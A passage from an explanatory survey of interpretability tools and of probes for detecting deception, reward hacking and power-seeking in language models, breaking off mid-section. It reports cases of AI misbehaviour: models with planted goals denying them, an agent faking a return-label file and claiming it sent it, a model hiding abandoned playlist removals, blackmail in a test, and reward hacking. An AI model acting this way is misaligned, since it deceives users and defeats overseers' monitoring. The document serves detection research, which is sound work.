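Here the W's and b's are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one latent. In the classic version, training minimises this quantity, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. A newer version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Neither version rewards the SAE for finding concepts that people would recognise. Researchers hope that an SAE limited to a few active latents per activation will learn meaningful ones.

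An SAE may have no latent for an idea that was rare in the text used to train it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on generic text and used it on a model with a planted tendency to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, which the reward model supposedly rewarded, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

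A further problem is that the dictionary depends partly on chance. The weights of an SAE start out as random numbers, which a random seed determines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order and only the seed changed. Each had 32,768 latents. An algorithm paired every latent in the first SAE with one in the second so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. The researchers counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

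Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE, with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the small model, and about 35% of the latents in any one of the nine still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and in an automatic test this description predicted the latent's activity well. The nearest latent in the other SAE seemed to respond to small groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that appeared in more SAEs were easier to describe.

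The overlap depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with the L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, even though people train them in the hope of missing fewer features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

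For an explorer, this is one more reason not to read much into the absence of a "deception" latent, since a second SAE with another seed may well turn up something new. It doesn't discredit a latent that appears in only one SAE. If steering with its direction changes the model's behaviour, that remains true whether or not another SAE would have found it. (Whether the latent reflects something the model learned in training is another matter, which calls for a comparison with a network whose weights are random.)

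Even a well-named latent can be inactive on inputs its name covers. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work, in which a latent for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because the SAE also has a latent for that word. Someone who used the first latent to count words beginning with L would then undercount them.

The DeepMind team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, now considers them a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for. It thinks researchers should instead build a dataset when they already know what they want to study.

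#### Model diffing

The search that found the toxic persona latent compared two versions of a model one latent at a time. In the simplest kind of diffing, a researcher runs both versions on the same texts and averages the difference between their activations:

δ = mean(h_after − h_before)

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this idea to models given extra training on one narrow subject. The comparison used only the first few tokens of random texts, so the input gave no hint of the subject. Adding the difference to the model's activations still made it write text resembling the extra training data. A researcher who didn't know the subject could therefore identify it by reading the model's output.

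But most models aren't trained so narrowly. A company's full training process covers a wide range of subjects, and an average difference would probably blur them together. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also argues that earlier comparisons fail to isolate the unusual changes that auditors care about. The paper offers two remedies. One takes the difference between the two models' weights and keeps only its dominant direction, which accounts for the largest part of the change. The other needs only the models' predictions, and amplifies the differences between them as the model writes.

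Diffing requires access to the earlier version, which outsiders often lack, and it can't reveal a trait that both versions have. It can also miss changes. Diff Mining, a method listed by the research training programme MATS, identified more than a third of the biases planted in its test models without targeted probing, but it may have missed many of the rest.

#### Natural language autoencoders

In a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer and its companion, the reconstructor, are both language models, and they form a loop:

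h → text → ĥ

As with an SAE, training aims to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², but ordinary language replaces the latents. The verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor reproduce it more closely. The reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the same descriptions.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started training without any preparation, the verbalizer produced nonsense. So they first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and trained both models on its summaries. After this warm start, the loop accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and this rose to 60% to 80% after full training.

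The two models might develop a private code, writing text that reads like English but carries its information in some hidden way. The researchers tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, the verbalizer's output sometimes contains false claims. Given an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, it produced a claim that the passage mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or details, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore looked for repeated themes in the output. Deleting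 a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

These rules of thumb come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the model plans or suspects, and these can't be checked against any text. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. This is one reason to let it describe an activation freely before asking it any questions, since a question such as whether the model thinks the user is Russian already suggests an answer.

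The method can miss things in several ways. It writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and researchers have to choose which tokens to examine. In one test, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. The verbalizer detected less evaluation awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the sample mostly missed the few sentences that expressed it. The results also depend on the layer. On the model with the planted reward-model bias, a verbalizer trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned the bias in general terms, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular examples. Activations may also contain information that no verbalizer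 can put into words.

#### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is based on a simpler question: if this activation were slightly stronger, which words would the model become more likely to say, now or later? A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. This one records how much each number in the final layer would change if somebody nudged each number in layer ℓ. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes the table for every layer and averages it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

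J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the activation and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies W_U, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The functions norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the researcher reads the top few words. An older tool, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies W_U directly. This assumes all layers represent things in the same way, and its output for the earlier layers is often meaningless.

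The lens averages over prompts because a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with its particular use of that word in that prompt. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the words near the top of the lens included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, lets people try the lens on open models. Its example is a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, which requires a model to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer eight.

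The lens returns single tokens, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next word. The reader also has to interpret the list of words. If "fake" appears while a model is taking a safety test, it might refer to the test or to something in the story.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens without changing what it returns. They explain that some token positions contribute very noisy sensitivities, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly amounts to throwing out the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words and uses a different rule, borrowed from the R-lens variant, for tracing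 effects back through the layers. In their tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or the R-lens. They ask readers to treat these findings as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

#### Single neurons

Researchers can read a model's neurons without first preparing an SAE, a verbalizer or a lens, and the neurons don't vary with the random seed of a second network. They largely gave up on this because some neurons respond to unrelated things, like the famous one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

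Several works from late 2026 argue that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon. Each neuron in an MLP adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what activates a neuron and what its vector contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based only on the texts that activate the neuron never mentions the name. In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

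Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread their main evidence for superposition. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, mostly to flaws in its design, made worse by weak tools. With a better design and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata is one of those colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent, and Cammarata describes *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* as a working hypothesis. Still, Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view at a different company.

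In practice, neurons seem useful but not outstanding. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the texts that activate them, automatic descriptions and the Jacobian lens. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron before and after finetuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The main risk is finding only a small part of a mechanism. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so one relevant neuron is probably not the whole mechanism.

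### Writing down a prediction

An interesting pattern found with any tool should lead to a prediction, and the DeepMind team insists that the prediction be about more than interpretability concepts. In its example, a latent has some causal effect, and the texts that activate it most suggest that it represents evaluation awareness. The team considers this weaker evidence than finding that a steering vector made from prompts about evaluation increases blackmail. The first claim depends on how someone interprets a list of texts, while the second can be checked by counting blackmail attempts.

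Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two examples that show what makes such a prediction convincing. In one, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

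The researchers point out a weakness in the couplet experiment. They had put "mouse" into the edited text, so the steering might just have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had been planning. In the second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. Making the word "penalty" more likely wouldn't explain that. But the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

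A prediction can also take very little work to test. In one case of language switching, Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The verbalizer's output had already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. If that output was right, the vodka wasn't necessary for the switch. The researchers replaced it with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian.

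The DeepMind team lets explorers choose their validation task after forming their idea, which is unavoidable if the idea came from exploring. This is harmless as long as nobody knows the result of the test when they choose it. An explorer can ensure this by writing down, before running anything on fresh transcripts, what the intervention should do and what result would count against the idea.

### Stopping or continuing

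The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising and to drop it if it isn't. The right limit depends on the cost of the experiments and the number of people involved, but researchers should set it before they start. Every few days they should ask what the big idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. When time runs out, they should look for a proxy task, ideally after talking to somebody outside the project. If they can't find one but want to carry on, they may extend the project once, again with a fixed limit. The team suggests that researchers switch to focused projects for a while to build skill if several explorations produce nothing.

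The team adopted these rules partly because it regretted how it had approached its work on SAEs. It had measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. This measure improved, but nobody could say how much the improvement mattered. Curiosity kept the project going, but the team feels that it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It learned more from testing specific predictions, such as that a probe built from a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false.

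Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studied evaluation awareness and the assistant direction, works more loosely. According to the DeepMind essay, the team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries everything, from latents and probes to steering, until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

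In the work on evaluation awareness, steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt blackmail more often, which suggested that its earlier good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, the result would have meant very little, since they might simply have found a way to make the model behave worse. Reducing how often the model said it was in a test was too easy a target, because many vectors eliminated such remarks completely without producing any blackmail. The researchers had to experiment further to understand what the vectors were doing, because they couldn't have learned this from any single score.

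The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at exploration and thinks its looser practice is justified for two reasons. Lindsey's team is among the first to see inside new frontier models and has access to private training data, so it has a good chance of finding something wherever it looks. It also has very good judgement about which leads to follow. The DeepMind team doesn't expect many of its readers to be in that position. A researcher studying an open model that hundreds of others have already examined has more reason to set a limit on exploration.

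Nobody has compared the two approaches under controlled conditions, and the successes of one experienced team are weak evidence for what others should do. But the assistant direction shows the risk of a strict time limit. The researchers took a month or two to find it. A two-week limit with a two-week extension would have given them only four weeks, so they might have found it just in time or had to give up first.

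## Searching for a named mechanism: deception, reward hacking and power-seeking

Researchers who already know what worries them can skip open-ended exploration and build a probe for it. They define the target, establish what the model believes, collect matched examples, train a classifier on the activations, set a threshold, and test the result on data unlike the training examples. Training is easy, and researchers more often go wrong when they decide what counts as a positive example or read too much into a score. Deception illustrates both problems well, because researchers have tried to detect it many times and still disagree about which examples count as deception.

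### Defining the target

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A transcript doesn't show that purpose. They illustrate the difficulty with three examples. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines to go out as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. Only the poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, is being strategic. One way to tell the dog from the poker player is to change what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

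Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues guess it was habit, because the training environment was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to tell.

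Many datasets try to get models to lie by putting them in a story, which adds another ambiguity because the model may only be playing a character. In an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would label the answer dishonest, although it isn't clear that the model was trying to fool anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it held to that identity so firmly that they think its belief about itself had really changed. By contrast, it almost always dropped the MASK characters when asked to stop role-playing.

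Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of purpose by targeting knowing falsehoods instead. Smith and colleagues had considered this target and saw two advantages. Falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a model that has misled someone without stating a falsehood may have to state one when asked directly what it did. But it's still unclear whether a fictional character's lie should count, and the researchers now have to say what the model believes.

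### Establishing what the model believes

Hollinsworth and colleagues' three tests of belief take very different amounts of work. The easiest is to check the conversation for clear evidence, such as a tool result that contradicts the model's answer. The label is then the same for any competent model, so the researchers built their training data from these cases and from falsehoods about well-known facts.

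To find out what models answer without pressure, the researchers asked each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only those that got the same answer every time. They then added a note claiming that the answer key marked a particular letter as correct. If a model switched to that letter and argued for it, they counted the answer as a knowing falsehood.

The test based on training data, used for planted goals, is the easiest to doubt, because a model could learn to recite a denial without representing anything the denial contradicts. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

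Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own and checked them more carefully. Some of these models treat every user as female, or every user as male, and deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers gave them tasks that depend on the user's gender but don't mention it, such as translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the planted belief in 78% of these unfamiliar tasks. An older model, which another team had trained to treat the user as female, assumed a male user 23% of the time.

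For the lies, they kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher already needs some way to detect lies, so every test set consists of lies that can be detected in at least one way. A probe's results on these may be a poor guide to lies that leave no such evidence.

### Collecting matched examples

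To keep a probe from learning something other than lying, researchers usually make the honest and false examples as alike as possible in every respect except lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' 163,016 training transcripts, a collection called FIBS, fall into 28 families, each covering a different format or subject. About three-quarters of the transcripts start from an existing dataset, to which the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The original answer may be honest or false, and so may the reply to the follow-up, so there are four combinations:

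| Original answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of the final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | Honest |

Neither the word "Yes" nor a false original answer is enough to predict the label, so the probe has to detect the relationship between the two. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly, controlled for transcript length and number of messages, and capped each family at 8,000 rows. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The collection is still quite artificial. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all of the text, so the probe mostly learns from a model reading lies it didn't write.

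A deception probe's performance can depend heavily on the examples used to train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. They discarded the activations from the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. They trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three factors accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

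The wording of the instructions used to build a probe in effect defines deception for that probe, whatever the researchers intended. The standard pair of instructions asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. On one part of MASK, where a model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows, the probe built from this pair had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A probe built from a pair about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

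Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which type of deception they are worried about and build a probe for it. Averaged over ten datasets, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.689. The best single alternative raised this by 0.032, while using the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is inflated, however, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the results on that same dataset. In a fairer test, they generated examples of 16 named types of deception and checked whether the probe written for each type did well on it. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 types but was among the top three on only eight. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but less reliably than the 0.108 gain suggests.

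Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained one probe on many kinds of falsehood. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Natarajan and colleagues' probes each learned from about 200 simple facts, and a single probe trained on a broader collection may detect more kinds of falsehood.

### Training the probe

The simplest probe measures how far an activation h lies along a learned direction w, then adds a constant b:

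s = w · h + b

With y = +1 for a false statement and y = −1 for an honest one, training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

log(1 + e^(−y s))

This quantity is small when false statements get high scores and honest statements get low ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one such probe at each of six layers and averaged the results. They also trained an "axial" probe, a small neural network that combines activations from several layers and tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the axial probe has about 7.6 million parameters, while the six simple probes have about 31,000 in total. The extra size made little difference on planted goals, where the median AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.90, but the axial probe was consistently better at spotting answers that followed a misleading answer key.

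When they read a probe after a follow-up question, they often fill in the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the difference:

contrast = s("Yes") − s("No")

The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the conversation that would raise both scores equally. It doesn't show that the probe detects something the model learned, since probes sometimes succeed even on networks with random weights.

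### Setting a threshold

Researchers usually set a probe's threshold by running it on harmless conversations and choosing the score that flags a small share of them, such as 1%. A mistake in this step can change a paper's main result. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and others, they found an error in the code that set the threshold. The original paper reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate, but after the correction recall was 73.2%.

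A threshold set correctly on one dataset may still fail on another. Hollinsworth and colleagues set one so that it flagged 5% of the honest answers in data held out from FIBS, then used it in the answer-key test. On seven of the nine models, the axial probe flagged between 53% and 97% of the false answers and at most 7% of the honest ones. On the other two, Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the axial probe and a similar design flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest answers.

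### Testing on unlike data

The harder test for a probe trained on FIBS is a transcript that doesn't show whether the model is lying. In the cleanest comparison, the Bird Labs model and a model without its goal gave the same denial, and the researchers removed the written reasoning from both transcripts. The probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the false ones at a 3% false positive rate.

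That is close to the best case. The researchers tested eight models with planted behaviours, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and compared each model's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of other goals. The table gives recall at a 2% false positive rate. "Self-report" means how strongly the model favours "No" over "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully.

| Planted behaviour | Probe's AUROC | Probe's recall | Self-report's recall |
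|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |
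| **Median** | **0.91** | **40%** | **39%** |

An AUROC of 99.7% on one goal is impressive, but a team auditing a new model should expect something nearer the median, which means missing more than half of the lies at this threshold. On average, looking inside the model with the probe worked no better than asking the model a question and reading the probabilities of its two possible answers (last column). The two methods fail on different models, though, so using both may be worthwhile.

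Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths result is less of a failure than it looks. In its reasoning, this model tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, rather than simply that it underperforms, and they argue that it may not believe it has the goal when asked about it without prior context. As their explanation predicts, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when they put an example of its underperformance earlier in the conversation. This prediction could have failed, so their explanation deserves some credit. But the probe may instead have done better because the visible bad answer is evidence against the model's denial, which makes the case more like the ones the probe learned from. It would also be unwise to treat every miss as proof that the model didn't believe what its makers had planted.

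Cooney and colleagues had tried lie detectors in the same setting a few months earlier, with much worse results. They report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told models to lie, the three detectors that didn't rely on the written reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

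Hollinsworth and colleagues summarise this as showing that probes were ineffective, which is a little harsh. The best probe, which reads the activation where the model answers "did you lie?", kept a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.75. An older design had the same AUROC, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but its balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 because its threshold was in the wrong place.

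On the seven shared behaviours, with the written reasoning left in, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the earlier probe. They calculate that their probe's architecture accounts for about half of the gap or all of it, depending on which layer they use for the comparison. They haven't separated the effects of the other differences, such as the very large training set. On the maths model, their probe did slightly worse than the earlier one.

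The probes did better on two other tests. One used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, but the test excluded most answers because they were neither clearly true nor clearly false. In SHADE-Arena, where agents secretly pursue a harmful side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

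In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test probes on less contrived lies. They give agents everyday jobs in simulated applications and add pressure, such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed superior. One agent was supposed to forward a return label but found the attachment unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model then compares each report with the record of what the agent saw and did, so classifying the report doesn't depend on guessing the agent's purpose.

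The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. At a 2% false positive rate it caught 21 of the 37 deceptive runs (56.8%), and at 1% it caught only seven (18.9%). The false positive rate is measured per turn, while recall is measured per run. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs lasting 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark.

The lies came from Gemini models, whose activations the researchers didn't have, so they replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probed that instead. The probe therefore detects how GLM represents transcripts of Gemini's deception. That may be useful for monitoring, but it can't show what was going on inside Gemini.

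### How many flags would be right

Suppose a company runs a probe on 100,000 of a model's statements, 100 of which are lies. The probe's recall is 94% and its false positive rate is 3%, as with the identical denials.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Lies** | 100 | 94 |
| **Honest statements** | 99,900 | 2,997 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | 3,091 |

Only 94 of the 3,091 flags, or about 3%, are correct. With the median recall for planted goals (40% at a 2% false positive rate), the probe would find 40 lies and raise 1,998 false alarms, so about 2% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at 94% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%. None of the hidden-goal results above was measured at a false positive rate that low, and several of the test sets have too few honest examples to measure it.

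The probe is still useful, because a flagged statement is about 30 times as likely to be a lie as one picked at random, and checking 3,091 statements carefully is much easier than checking 100,000. Its value to a company monitoring a model in production depends on whether the company has the resources for that second check. A single flag is very weak grounds for accusing a model of lying.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector will help auditors find bad behaviour alongside other tools, which requires only a moderate signal. The stronger hope is that it could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95% confidence, which they consider well out of reach for the methods they tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results strengthen the case for the weaker hope, but a detector that misses more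 than half of the lies about a typical planted goal can't provide that level of confidence when it detects no lie.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the scoring's designers didn't intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. It is often easier to label than deception, because researchers don't have to determine what the model was trying to make anyone believe. They can check answers that score well against a stricter measure of what they wanted, and treat those that fail it as likely hacks.

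Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that probes are promising for monitoring and discovering reward hacking in coding environments, citing work from September 2026 by Bergen, Bhalla and others on doing this during evaluations. An earlier study shows more clearly what can go wrong with the labels. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters, either on ordinary instructions or on examples of reward hacking. They passed the activations through sparse autoencoders and trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart. To score an answer, they averaged the classifiers' estimates over its tokens and over several layers.

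They then tested the detector on versions it had never seen, trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Measured against GPT-4o's judgement of each answer, the detector's F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, and has a maximum of 1) ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The estimated probability of hacking also rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data. In Llama, this probability was highest early in the reasoning and then declined, whereas in Qwen it rose toward the end.

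The classifiers' training labels record which version of the model wrote the text, not whether a particular answer was a hack. Narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, so the classifiers might partly be detecting that training rather than hacking. A signal that grows with the share of hacking examples fits both explanations equally well. A sharper test would compare hacks and honest answers from the same version of the model.

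*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It breaks the precursors of reward hacking into three targets: whether the model judges a solution to be correct, whether it predicts that the solution will score well, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. The researchers show the same fixed solutions to the model at different stages of training and probe it while it assesses them. If they probed it while it wrote its own solutions, they might only detect whichever exploit it was using at that stage. However, a model assessing a finished solution may not be in the same internal state as a model that is cheating.

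### Power-seeking

There is little evidence on power-seeking. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early work on finding and controlling directions for high-level concepts, lists power-seeking among the safety problems its methods might help with. But no published probe for power-seeking seems to have been tested on known cases, with measured error rates, at anything like the scale of FIBS. A lie detector might catch a model that lies about seeking power, but it would miss one that seeks power openly or is never asked about it.

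Labelling is probably a large part of the difficulty. A false statement can be checked against a record, but an agent that asks for more computing time or wider permissions may need them for its job. Whether the request counts as power-seeking depends on the agent's purpose, which is again hard to determine. If a probe had been trained with the apparent cases of self-preservation from the Gemini 2.5 Pro shutdown experiment as positive examples, it might have learned to detect confusion instead.

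Researchers could do what Hollinsworth and colleagues did with deception, and define the behavior by something they can check in a record rather than by its purpose. For instance, they might label cases in which an agent gives itself permissions after its instructions have made clear that the task doesn't require them. This would leave out subtler ways of gaining influence, but it would let researchers measure recall and false positives.

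### What the definition leaves out

Targeted search typically misses whatever its definition leaves out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It made the additions, then abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the whole task as complete and told the user about the additions without mentioning the removals. What it said about the additions was true, and it deceived the user mainly by omission. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their probes don't aim to detect statements that are true but misleading. The model might lie if asked about the removals, but someone would have to think to ask.

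Including omissions in the definition isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues include them and trained separate probes for concealment and evasive wording, but only two of the 39 deceptive runs in their combined test involved no other kind of deception. Their results therefore provide very little evidence about whether a probe can detect concealment.

High recall doesn't rule out this error, because recall is measured only on cases labelled as positive. Before trusting a probe, it makes sense to write down several harmful cases that would count as honest under its definition and run the probe on them.

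## Counting false discoveries among many candidates

Building one probe gives a researcher one result to check, but searching an SAE for latents related to deception may give 32,768 candidates, some of which will look good by chance. When no relationship exists, a test at the 5% level wrongly reports one about one time in 20. Testing every latent would therefore produce about 1,638 false positives if none of them were related to the label.

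Even if a few of the latents were related to deception, most of the list would still be false hits, just as most of a lie detector's flags can be wrong when lies are rare. If 300 latents were related to deception and the test detected 240 of them, the 32,468 unrelated latents would still add about 1,623 false hits, or 87% of the list.

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they analyzed the scans without correcting for the number of places tested, they found apparent activity in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this study.

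### Correcting for the number of tests

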